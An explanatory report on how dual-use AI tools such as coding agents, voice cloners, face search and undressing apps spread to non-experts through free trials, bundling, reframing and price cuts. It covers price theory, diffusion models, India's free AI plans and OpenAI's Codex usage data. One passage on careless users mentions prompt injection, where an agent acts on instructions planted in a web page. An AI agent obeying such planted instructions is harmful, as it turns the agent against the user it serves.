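# How misuse-relevant AI tools spread to non-expert users through free access and bundling

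## What these tools are and how they reach people they were not made for

A misuse-relevant tool is an AI product with a capability that can cause serious harm when someone uses it carelessly or with bad intent. Most such tools are dual use, meaning the same capability serves legitimate and harmful ends. A program that finds security holes, for example, helps a thief as much as the engineer who wants to close them. The provider normally builds, prices or describes the tool first for one group of intended users, such as programmers, detectives or audio editors. Non-expert users, who lack the training that the tool's field normally requires, start using it later because the provider makes it free for a while, adds it to something they already have, renames it or cuts the price.

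Companies make AI tools free or bundle them with other products for ordinary commercial reasons, and most of the people who gain access use them for ordinary things. The concern is the minority who misuse them, but it is hard to establish how many there are or whether their number grows in proportion to the audience, partly because nobody tracks the harm as carefully as companies count their users.

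### Four examples

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code and acts on files and websites for its user. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both began as tools for software developers. A criminal who can't program could use such an agent to write malicious software that they could not have written alone. A well-meaning user could also lose a year of financial records if the agent misread an instruction and deleted them. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch notice for a version meant for office work, warns that the agent can delete files when told to and may misread instructions.

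Face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns likely matches. Clearview AI sold its version to police and said it had collected more than 3 billion images from Facebook, LinkedIn and other sites. BuzzFeed News found that officers sometimes used it without training or oversight. An officer who mistakes a weak match for an identification can put an innocent person under suspicion, and anyone with an account could try to identify a protester or a stranger for private reasons.

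Undressing apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image. They are a poor example of tools reaching people they were not made for, because the harmful use is the advertised one and it is hard to name a professional group they were built for. The vast majority explicitly target women, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Children were probably not the expected customers, but schools have reported pupils making such pictures of classmates, most of them girls. The same capability can also appear in a general image tool offered for other purposes, as it did in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

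Voice-cloning tools copy a person's voice from a recording and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Speechify, one of the better-known providers, began with its founder's wish for help with his own dyslexia, and its cloning feature needs a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), in which the advocacy group asks US regulators to act against the company. Audio editors and narrators have good uses for voice cloning, but scammers have used it to imitate relatives in distress, as well as celebrities and politicians. This danger prompted Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six companies lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning.

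### How providers widen the audience

A free trial is access without payment for a limited time or a limited amount of use. Clearview gave individual police officers free trials, most of which allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. A free tier is a permanent unpaid plan with usage limits, and it may leave out some features. Speechify's free plan for voice production includes about ten minutes of speech but no voice cloning, which requires at least the $19-a-month plan. A rule that only paying users may use a feature is called a paywall. Some services don't have one for cloning. In the Consumer Reports test, four charged nothing for a custom voice clone, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

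Bundling means including a tool in another product or subscription that people already have. In February 2026 OpenAI added Codex to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans "for a limited time" (OpenAI, 2026). In July it merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on every plan, including Free (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Someone who installs the app to ask a chatbot questions now has a coding agent in the same menu.

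Reframing presents the same capability under a new name, purpose or interface to suit a wider audience. Willison (2026), a programmer and longtime blogger, had argued for some time that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent presented as a developer tool, and that it needed an interface without a command line and a name that would not deter non-developers. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the name had put non-developers off. Cowork, released in January 2026, addressed both the interface and the name. Anthropic calls it "the same capability with a simplified experience".

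Cowork also became cheaper to use. On 12 January it required a subscription costing $100 or $200 a month, but four days later the $20 subscription was enough.

Within one week, Anthropic changed the name, interface and price of the same underlying agent, so any of these changes could explain a rise in users. Some of the rise might have happened anyway. Before Cowork existed, Anthropic's marketing and data staff had already begun to choose Claude Code over the company's chat product, and the company saw customers do the same. In this case, the reframing followed interest from people outside the tool's original audience at least as much as it attracted them.

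A provider can also give more people access to a tool while restricting parts of it. It can use a misuse classifier, a program that checks requests or outputs and blocks harmful ones, or verified access, which limits a capability to people who have proved who they are or what work they do. Both work best while the provider runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer can't recall the files.

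### Access, uptake, ability and misuse

Discussion of these tools often runs four things together. Access means that a person could use the tool if they chose to. Uptake means that they do use it. Ability means that with the tool they could cause a harm that would otherwise have been beyond them, or harder. Misuse is what Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The relation between them is easiest to see as a multiplication:

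misusers = people with access × share who use the tool × share of users who misuse it

Ability bears on the last share, and on how much damage each misuser does.

In an invented example, a paid tool has 1 million users and 1 in 10,000 misuses it, which makes 100 misusers. The company makes the tool free, and 9 million more people start using it. They are mostly curious office workers, and only 1 in 100,000 of them misuses it, which adds 90 misusers. The rate of misuse has fallen by about four-fifths, but the number of misusers has nearly doubled. If 50 of the 90 new misusers had been doing the same thing with a rival's product, the world has gained only 40 misusers. The number of new users alone doesn't show any of these changes.

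Each step can also fail on its own. Access often leads to little adoption. For example, two police employees in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches on Clearview, and the department then decided not to buy it.

How widely a tool is used reveals little about what it enables people to do. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better a person does a task with an AI tool than with ordinary resources such as web search. The comparison matters because a novice who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot might have found it in a library. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a primary label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence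 does not always show.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a system's capability as neutral, and risky only because of what people intend and do with it. Anderljung and Hazell add that a person usually needs more than AI to cause harm. In their Misuse Chain, an actor combines AI and non-AI capabilities, then carries out the misuse, which causes harm by some route, such as people seeing the content. A design for a poison, for example, harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it. Misuse can also involve hardly any gain in ability, as when an experienced fraudster uses a voice cloner just to save time.

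Professionals who fight online abuse expect easier tools to bring in more offenders. In the interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), they said that AI tools require little technical skill and so widen the range of potential bad actors, citing teenagers with undressing apps as an example. Their view deserves weight because they see abuse up close, but it is mainly a judgement about who could now do harm, and only partly about who is doing it.

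Figures on harm should be read with the same care. The Consumer Federation of America cites Speechify's $19 price alongside the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impostor scams in 2025. That sum includes scams that didn't use a cloned voice, so it shows the scale of impostor scams but not how much of the money was stolen with the help of cloning. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded cyberattacks is also ambiguous, because better detection would increase the count too.

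### Who the newcomers are

People picture an outsider who means harm, such as a scammer who could not have imitated a voice before or a would-be hacker who could not write the program. The definition of misuse above covers only this kind of person. Anderljung and Hazell deliberately exclude accidents and incompetent use.

Careless users can also do serious damage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of accounts that Anthropic banned, describes a hypothetical beginner with almost no harmful intent who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. Careless users can also expose themselves to attackers, since an agent that reads a web page may act on instructions planted there, a trick known as prompt injection. Anthropic raised this risk in the Cowork notice and added that Cowork might be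 the first tool of its kind that a user had tried. Programmers have at least some protective habits, such as keeping copies and reading a command before approving it, but a person who came for help with expense receipts may have none.

By far the largest group is almost certainly people who neither intend harm nor cause any, though nobody has published a count. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 1 million people a week used Codex for work outside software development, with examples such as budget reviews and slide decks. Undressing apps are an exception. Most of their users do cause harm, because using such an app on a picture of someone who has not agreed to it is itself harmful.

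### What wide access is good for

These tools also have important benefits. OpenAI says its finance staff used these agents to cut month-end closing from days to hours. The company is praising its own product, but this kind of gain is believable, and it goes to people who could never have written the software themselves. Text-to-speech helps people who struggle to read. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and two police departments told BuzzFeed News that they had used Clearview in child exploitation cases. In computer security, defenders need the same skill at finding flaws as attackers do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions may hold defenders back. Free access matters most to people with the least money. Bengio and colleagues put the share of people using AI below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where $20 a month is a far bigger obstacle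 than in California.

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing misuse and preserving good use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They accept that restricting a capability may well prevent more good use than bad, and they see this as a real drawback. They still think restrictions are justified when other measures fall short, the possible harm is high and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. Blocking undressing apps is easy to justify because almost nothing of value is lost. Restricting coding agents is much harder to justify because the ability to run code on a real computer makes them both dangerous and useful.

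### What the evidence can show

Each kind of evidence about how access leads to harm has its own limits. Usage records, published or leaked, show how many people used a tool, who they were, and sometimes what they used it for. They rarely show whether a session did any damage, and companies choose which figures to publish. Before-and-after comparisons track the volume of some activity across a change in price or access. They come closest to showing the effect of that change, provided that nothing else changed in the same weeks. Surveys and measurements of websites can estimate how common a harm is, though victims of fraud and sexual abuse often keep quiet. Controlled trials compare people given an AI tool with people given ordinary resources, ideally assigned at random. They measure ability but not intent, because the participants are volunteers doing what the researchers ask. *Evaluating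 Human-AI Safety* finds that many existing experiments on harmful uplift had too few participants or lacked a proper control group. Reports on banned accounts are the most direct evidence of misuse, but they cover only the misuse that somebody caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, chosen from a larger number because their records were detailed enough to classify. That sample can show what offenders ask a coding agent to do, but not what share of users are offenders.

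## Theory and price evidence on free and bundled products

Cutting a price to zero often attracts far more people than an equal cut between two positive prices. Researchers call this the zero-price effect. Ordinary price theory gives no reason to expect it, because the theory treats zero as just the lowest price. In that theory, a tool that drops from $2 to $1 gains the people who value it between $1 and $2, and a tool that drops from $1 to nothing gains those who value it below $1.

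### Why a price of zero is different

Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely published the best-known tests of how people respond to a zero price in *Zero as a Special Price* (2007). At a stand in a public building, they offered passers-by one chocolate each, either a Lindt truffle or a much plainer Hershey's Kiss. When the truffle cost 15 cents and the Kiss 1 cent, about 73 per cent of buyers chose the truffle. When the researchers cut both prices by one cent, making the Kiss free, 69 per cent of those who took a chocolate chose the Kiss.

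The share of all customers who bought a truffle fell from about 36 to 19 per cent, even though the truffle cost 14 cents more than the other chocolate both times. A cut of one cent might tempt in people who had wanted neither chocolate, but anyone who thought the truffle worth the extra 14 cents should still have thought so.

The free Kiss was still the more popular choice when the researchers repeated the test in a cafeteria where the cashier added the chocolate to the lunch bill, which suggests that people weren't choosing it just to avoid the trouble of finding a coin. The researchers also offered a choice between a free $10 Amazon gift certificate and a $20 certificate for $7. Most people took the free one, although the $20 certificate would have left them $13 better off. When the prices were $1 and $8, most chose the $20 certificate.

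Shampanier and colleagues prefer an emotional explanation. According to the reference entry *Zero price effect*, a free option has no downside, and people respond to it more warmly. The effect shrank when the researchers made people compare the two options before choosing.

The zero-price effect extends beyond chocolates. Baumbach (2016), in *The zero-price effect in a multicomponent product context*, replicated it for products made up of several parts, which are closer to bundles. Hossain and Saini (2015) found that it is stronger for things people buy for pleasure. If that carries over to AI, making a face-swapping toy free should widen its audience more than making a bookkeeping agent free, though nobody seems to have tested this.

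A free price can also reduce demand. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire*, people look harder at the burdens of using a product, such as time, effort and risk, when it is free. When those burdens were high, more people wanted the product at a very low price than for nothing. The burdens of a command-line coding agent are high for an office worker, who must install it, learn it and trust it with files. Making the agent free might achieve little until the provider also makes it easy to use.

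A zero price has a different effect on how much each person takes. Experiments that Zhang, Lane and Grisolia build on found that when items are free, social manners lead people to feel that one or two is a decent amount to take. Manners probably do little to limit software use, because a user who asks for another image doesn't leave less for anyone else. The provider's usage limits hold people back instead.

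### How products spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) is the standard account of how new things spread. According to Rogers, people take up an innovation sooner when it is clearly better than what they have, fits their habits, is easy to understand, lets them try it first and has results that others can see. A free trial increases the chance to try a tool first, which Rogers called trialability. A new name and a simpler interface, such as Anthropic gave its coding agent, make the tool seem easier to understand and a better fit for office work.

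Rogers also sorted adopters by how early they adopt. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, followed by early adopters (13.5 per cent), an early majority and a late majority (34 per cent each) and laggards (16 per cent). These shares come from dividing a bell curve at fixed points, so they are a convention rather than a finding about any particular product. His descriptions of the groups are more useful here. Innovators tend to understand the technology and can cope when it goes wrong, while later groups rely more on what people around them are doing. The kind of people who use a tool therefore changes as its audience grows, even if the provider changes nothing.

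Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned this kind of account into an equation in 1969, using sales of household goods such as televisions and clothes dryers. The number of new adopters in a period equals the number of people who have yet to adopt, multiplied by their chance of adopting in that period. That chance has a fixed part, for people who decide on their own or because of advertising, and a part that grows with the share of people who already have the product:

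n(t) = (p + q × N(t) / M) × (M − N(t))

Here n(t) is the number of new adopters in period t, N(t) is the number who have adopted so far, and M is the number who will ever adopt. Bass's *p* measures outside influence on adoption, and *q* measures the influence of other users. In a 1990 review, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found that, averaged over many products, *p* is about 0.03 a year and *q* about 0.38.

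A provider can change each of these quantities. A lower price or a friendlier interface raises M, because more people would consider the tool. A free trial raises *p*, because trying the tool costs less. A bundle adds many users to N at once, and those users then attract others. As an invented example, suppose M is 1 million and the averages above apply. If the tool starts with no users, it gains 30,000 in its first year. If a bundle supplies 200,000 users on the first day, each remaining person's chance of adopting the tool that year rises from 3 to 10.6 per cent, and about 85,000 of the remaining 800,000 join.

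That result overstates the bundle's effect because it assumes that all 200,000 people use the tool and that others notice. Someone who never opens the agent in their menu influences nobody. The equation also doesn't let people stop using the product, which was reasonable for clothes dryers but isn't for apps. Extended versions of the model allow for this and for changes in price. None of them distinguishes fraudsters from other users, so they can help forecast how many people will use a tool but not what they will do with it.

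### Defaults and small obstacles

A bundle also saves people effort. To use a separate tool, they have to hear about it, create an account, perhaps enter a payment card, install something and learn it. Some people drop out at each step, including some who would have liked the tool.

Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from pension saving. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large US company that began to enrol new staff in its savings plan unless they opted out. Some 86 per cent of them took part, against 49 per cent of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. The plan was equally generous to both groups, and far more money was at stake than the price of a chocolate. People may have put off the paperwork, or taken the default as the company's advice.

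Defaults affect both who gets AI tools and who pays for them. When a feature is inside an app that people already open every day, they do not have to decide to acquire it. Codex has reached many ChatGPT users this way, although its growth also reflects better models and heavy publicity. When a free period ends, a subscription that renews by default brings in revenue from users who take no action.

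Asking for a payment card puts people off, but it also gives the provider some idea of who they are. A mobile operator can identify users without that deterrent. Operators offer AI companies "millions of users, verified identities and frictionless distribution", according to Business Today's *From ‘free for a year’ to card on file*. A free account obtained through a phone contract is therefore much easier to trace than one that needs only an email address, which matters to anyone planning a crime.

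### Cheaper computing

Companies can give AI away on this scale partly because it has become so much cheaper to run. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. The research group Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50.

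These rates come from comparisons made before the middle of 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The rates also hold quality constant, whereas users usually move on to newer models. An agent working through a long job also uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. Perplexity, an AI search company, for example, gave away its subscription in India but charges heavy users extra for Perplexity Computer, a tool that breaks a job into steps and passes them to several models, according to NDTV Profit's *We Don't Talk About Finances*.

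Falling costs also change who can build a capable model in the first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse the cost of training, the large one-off computation that produces a model. Better chips supply more computing per dollar, and better algorithms need less computing to reach a given performance. In their notation, *i* is the money spent, *f_h* converts it into computing, *f_a* converts computing into performance, and the result is performance *p*:

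p = f_a( f_h( i ) )

(This *p* is unrelated to Bass's *p*.) Both functions improve over time, sometimes greatly. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which also helps the biggest spenders. In their hypothetical example, a large company is the first to reach a capability X, a medium-sized firm follows some years later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large company has moved well beyond X.

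If Pilz and colleagues are right, new dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the hands of a few large developers and then spread. Developers can use the interval to test the model, warn others and build defences, for example by using the stronger model to find software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work badly where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

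They also point out that some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little, and that smaller developers then catch up. Voice cloning may be close to that point. Once a cloned voice is good enough to fool a worried parent on the phone, further improvement is worth little to a scammer, so the leading companies can't stay ahead by offering a better version.

The basic argument assumes that people use only models they train themselves, but almost no non-experts train models. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption later in the paper to allow for products built on a company's model and for open-weight releases. These two routes matter far more for non-expert users than the cost of training, but training costs still limit how long one company's restrictions can work. A paywall or a block on one tool keeps a capability scarce only until a rival can afford to build something similar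 and offers it without the same restrictions.

### The giveaways in India

In 2025 three AI companies made paid plans free for very large numbers of people in India, starting with Perplexity. In July the mobile operator Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally costs about $200. Users needed no card at first, but about six months later Perplexity began to ask for one, telling them by email that this was to "protect the program for legitimate users". An analyst quoted by Business Today saw the request as a way to find out which users were serious about paying. The offer closed to new users on 16 January 2026 (Rahul M, 2026, *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000*). Airtel replaced it with a free year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool with generative AI features.

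Google's offer came through Reliance Jio, another mobile operator, on 30 October 2025. Customers on unlimited 5G plans got 18 months of Google AI Pro, which Reliance Industries valued at ₹35,100 per user, or nearly $400 (*Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution*, 2025). The plan includes higher limits on image and video generation. Google started with people aged 18 to 25 (Woodward and Ben-Yair, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, 2025) and later opened the offer to other eligible customers.

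OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan, in India in August 2025. It said that paid subscriptions there more than doubled in the first month, according to India Today's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go free for a year to Indian users*. That growth came from the low price, before the plan was offered free. From 4 November, OpenAI offered new users 12 months free without going through a telecom operator, but they had to provide a card or a bank payment account. The plan then renews at ₹399 a month (about $4.40) unless they cancel, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*.

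Only the Perplexity offer has run long enough to show much about what happens afterwards. CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app downloads and spending. Perplexity had at most 2.6 million monthly users in India before the offer and 22 million at the peak. People downloaded the app 56 million times in seven months, more than nine times the earlier total. Downloads fell by more than 90 per cent once the offer closed to new users, but the app still had about 14 million monthly users in July 2026, five times as many as before the offer.

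Even at the peak, the 22 million users equalled only about 6 per cent of the 360 million Airtel customers who could have had the plan for free, and some of those users were not Airtel customers.

The 14 million figure does not measure how many people stayed once they had to pay, because Airtel customers could claim the free year until January 2026 and most of them still had months left in July. Revenue is a better guide, and Perplexity's income in India from subscriptions and in-app purchases rose by about 60 per cent after the promotion. CFi.CN cautions that this total includes people who forgot to cancel. Some Airtel users complained on social media of unexpected charges, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*.

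Spending was also low to begin with. Das Gupta (2026), in *India witnesses 16% of total global downloads of Gen AI apps*, reported from Sensor Tower data that Indians spent only $48 million on all generative AI apps in 2025. If all 14 million Perplexity users paid the normal $17 a month, they would spend more than $2.8 billion a year, so only a small minority can be paying that much through the app.

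Free access reduced OpenAI's revenue in India at first. ChatGPT's revenue there fell 33 per cent in November 2025 and 32 per cent in December, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. Exame's *Índia lidera downloads de apps de IA* (2026) describes these as falls from the same months a year earlier, so it isn't clear how sharp the drop was from October. Some drop was certain because OpenAI gave the free year to existing Go subscribers. Exame also reports 180 million monthly ChatGPT users in India in January 2026, but that total covers every plan, so it doesn't show how many users the offer added.

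The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, so it is too early to know who stayed. Jio customers who have kept an eligible plan will reach the end of the 18 months in late April 2027 at the earliest.

The giveaways do not explain all of India's AI boom. Downloads of generative AI apps were already 320 per cent higher than a year earlier in September 2025 and 260 per cent higher in October, before the Google offer could have had much effect and before OpenAI's began. Perplexity averaged 8 million downloads a month during its offer, while all AI apps in India averaged about 50 million a month over the year. Cheap phones, publicity and a fashion for AI-generated pictures were also drawing people in. Without a similar country that had no giveaways for comparison, nobody can say how much each factor contributed to the growth.

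Sensor Tower's figures also don't show what people did with the tools or whether they had any relevant training. Perplexity Pro is mainly a search product, so its growth is weak evidence about misuse. The Google and OpenAI plans are more relevant because both include image generation, but the reports on them cover users and revenue, not harm.

### A worked example

The effect of free access on safety depends on the number of users, the share who intend harm, and the share of those whom safeguards stop. In an invented example, a tool has 10,000 paying professionals, and 1 in 10,000 intends harm, which makes one bad user. The provider then makes the tool free, and the number of users rises to 500,000. If the same share intends harm, there are now 50 bad users, and safeguards must stop 49 of them, or 98 per cent, to keep the number who succeed at one.

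Intent alone is not enough, because a would-be attacker has to succeed. Suppose that 80 per cent of the professionals could carry out the harm with the tool, but only 20 per cent of novices. The expected number of successful misusers is then 0.8 before the change and 10 after it. Safeguards have to stop 92 per cent of them to get back to 0.8. (The 10 treats everyone as a novice. Counting the original professionals separately makes it 10.6, which changes the answer by less than a percentage point.) The general rule is:

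share to stop = 1 − (successful misusers before ÷ successful misusers after)

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the professionals as they were.

| Assumption changed | Successful misusers once free | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 92% |
| 50,000 users, not 500,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 5% of novices could succeed | 2.5 | 68% |
| 80% of novices could succeed | 40 | 98% |
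| 1 in 100,000 newcomers intends harm | 1 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 newcomers intends harm | 100 | 99.2% |

The share of newcomers who intend harm is the most important assumption here, because it could easily be ten times higher or lower than anyone's guess. The quantities multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, but the others are less uncertain. A provider can count its users, and controlled trials can estimate how many novices succeed. If the true success rate is above 20 per cent, it can be at most five times higher.

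The share of misuse that safeguards must stop depends on how new users compare with existing ones. If 1 in 1,000 of both groups intended harm, there would be 8 successful misusers before and 100 after, and the safeguards would still have to stop 92 per cent, though the remaining harm would be ten times greater. People who try a tool because it came with their phone plan may be less likely to intend harm than those who sought it out and paid, but some fraudsters may have been waiting for a free version because they didn't want to leave card details.

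## Usage data on coding agents offered to office workers

Coding agents are the best-documented case of a misuse-relevant tool spreading beyond its intended users. OpenAI and Anthropic each widened access to their coding agents in stages, then published a study of who was using them and for what.

### From the command line to the office

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line program for software developers. More than a million developers used it in the month before the start of February 2026. On 2 February, OpenAI released a desktop app for Mac and doubled paying customers' usage limits. It also gave Free and Go users temporary access that day, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said would last two months, according to Willison. This was a free trial bundled with the ChatGPT accounts those users already had. A Windows version of the app followed on 4 March.

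OpenAI aimed its next changes to Codex at office workers. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) describes an April update that let Codex work on the user's computer in the background and extended it further beyond programming. On 2 June OpenAI added six plugins, packages of instructions and connections to other software, for data analysts, marketing teams, salespeople, product designers, investors and bankers. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) advertised them as needing "no coding". The plugins mainly presented the same agent in a new way, although links to programs such as Salesforce also made it more useful.

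In July, OpenAI merged Codex with the ChatGPT desktop app, bundling the two with no announced end date. The same day, it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent built on Codex technology and advertised for tasks such as budgets, campaign briefs and sales meetings. Much like Anthropic's move from Claude Code to Cowork, this reframed a coding agent as a tool for office work. People on free plans could use Work only in the desktop app, since the web and mobile versions were limited to paid plans.

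Anthropic brought Cowork down to its $20 plan within days. OpenAI took about two months to do the same with dots, its personal agents, which stay on and act without a prompt. Dots arrived in September on the Pro plan and some business plans, and OpenAI had extended them to the $20 Plus plan by early December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). On Enterprise plans, dots are on by default unless the company switches them off.

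| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind of change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 January | Cowork opens on $100 and $200 plans, then on the $20 plan | Reframing, then a price cut | Simpler interface |
| 2 February | Codex opens to Free and Go users for a limited time | Free trial, delivered as a bundle | Desktop app, doubled limits for payers, a new model within days |
| 16 April | Codex update for office work | Reframing | Background use of the computer, a new model a week later |
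| 2 June | Six plugins for particular jobs | Reframing | Connections to 62 apps |
| 9 July | Codex joins the ChatGPT desktop app on every plan | Bundle | ChatGPT Work and a new model on the same day |
| Early December | Dots reach the $20 plan | Price cut | Temporarily higher limits |

### What OpenAI counted

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of who took up Codex. They compared people on personal plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), people on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Their growth chart uses a 3 per cent sample of users, and their comparison of tasks uses a 4 per cent sample. They estimated task difficulty from 0.1 per cent of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. Automated classifiers labelled the requests, so no researcher read them. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid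 contractors from universities, and the company's finance chief was among the people who reviewed the paper.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. To find out whether programmers accounted for the growth, researchers used a classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use. They then grouped users by their most common label over 30 days and counted everyone outside the software group as a non-developer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that since August 2025 the number of non-developers had grown 137-fold on individual plans, 189-fold in organisations and 12-fold among OpenAI's staff.

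Fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users, meaning those who had used either ChatGPT or Codex, had used Codex in the previous 28 days. The share was 17.3 per cent in organisations, and at OpenAI nearly everyone had used it.

Growth of 137-fold is compatible with a share below 1 per cent because the growth started from almost nothing. OpenAI didn't publish the number of non-developers using Codex in August 2025, but it can be roughly estimated. Codex had about 5 million weekly users in early June 2026. Non-developers made up about 20 per cent of them by one of the company's counts, and 30 to 40 per cent by a more detailed breakdown from Johnston and colleagues, so there were between 1 and 2 million. Dividing by 137 or 189 gives between 5,000 and 15,000 people worldwide in August 2025. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the growth chart counts people active over 28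 days and the 5 million counts people active in a week.

The few people who adopted Codex used it heavily. It produced 16.5 per cent of the output tokens that individual users got from ChatGPT and Codex combined, and 63.3 per cent in organisations. Counting users therefore understates how much work people now hand to agents.

### Who counts as a non-developer

OpenAI checked its classifier against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled more than 90 per cent of the engineers as developers and more than 90 per cent of the sales staff as general office workers. Those jobs are easier to classify than product manager or statistician, and the check didn't cover customers.

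A bigger problem is that the label is based on what people ask for, which may have little to do with their training. A programmer who mostly uses Codex to edit documents counts as a non-developer, and an accountant who mostly asks it for scripts counts as a developer. The accountant's case matters more for misuse, because security researchers worry about people who can't program getting an agent to write code for them, and this classifier would count those people as developers. The 137-fold rise therefore mostly measures people using Codex for tasks such as documents, spreadsheets and research. Any growth in novices writing software is counted in the developer figures.

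Some office workers also use coding agents to write code. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for office workers who use Codex. In a given week, 72 per cent of them produced things such as reports and spreadsheets. The figure for writing code was 46 per cent, apparently on the same measure, which counts a worker in every category that applies. OpenAI also says that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the Codex work done by its own business staff.

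For some organisations, Johnston and colleagues also had real job titles, which are better evidence of who the users were. The average engineer in those organisations got 26.8 per cent of their output from Codex, compared with 1.9 per cent for the average person in a legal job. By that measure, Codex had hardly reached lawyers outside OpenAI by June 2026.

The growth chart may also exaggerate the rise. It seems to sort users by what they asked for in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If so, anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and stopped using it before May would have no label, and leaving them out would make the starting number too small.

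### Did wider access cause the growth?

On their growth chart, Johnston and colleagues marked the dates when OpenAI launched the Mac app with free access, launched the Windows app and released a later update. These launches may not explain all of the rise, because models were improving over the same months. Altman told staff in February that Codex had grown by about 50 per cent in a week, just after the desktop app and a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Those two launches were too close together to separate their effects. Use had also doubled between mid-December, when OpenAI released an earlier model, and 2 February, so Codex was growing fast before Free and Go users got access.

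When Codex reached 3 million weekly users in the spring, OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* credited record use of its agents to another model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, a week after the update for office work. Users were also handing over much bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of sampled individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. An AI model estimated these times, so they are rough, but a twelvefold rise is too large to be explained by a slightly unreliable classifier. Many people would probably have wanted such a tool even if OpenAI had kept its price the same.

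The growth in organisations is hard to explain by free access. The trial covered Free and Go users, but the number of non-developers multiplied fastest on Business and Enterprise plans, which the trial did not cover. The comparison of 189 with 137 is weak evidence, since both figures depend on small starting numbers. Free access may have helped indirectly. Friar (2026) argues in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people who know ChatGPT at home bring that familiarity to work. Friar is OpenAI's finance chief and was making a case to investors and customers, but the idea is plausible. Nobody has measured the effect.

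OpenAI's own staff are a more revealing comparison because they could use AI without limits throughout the period. In January 2026 the company's engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of those two departments' AI output reached about 20 per cent by early April and 75 per cent within another month. The price they faced hadn't changed, but the tool had, and OpenAI was also running training sessions and collecting feedback. Staff at an AI company are under unusual pressure to use its products, but their experience suggests that free access alone does little to get people using a coding agent if they don't yet see how it could help with their work.

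Johnston and colleagues can't say much about the plugins or the July merger, because their data end on 11 June, nine days after the plugins came out and a month before the merger.

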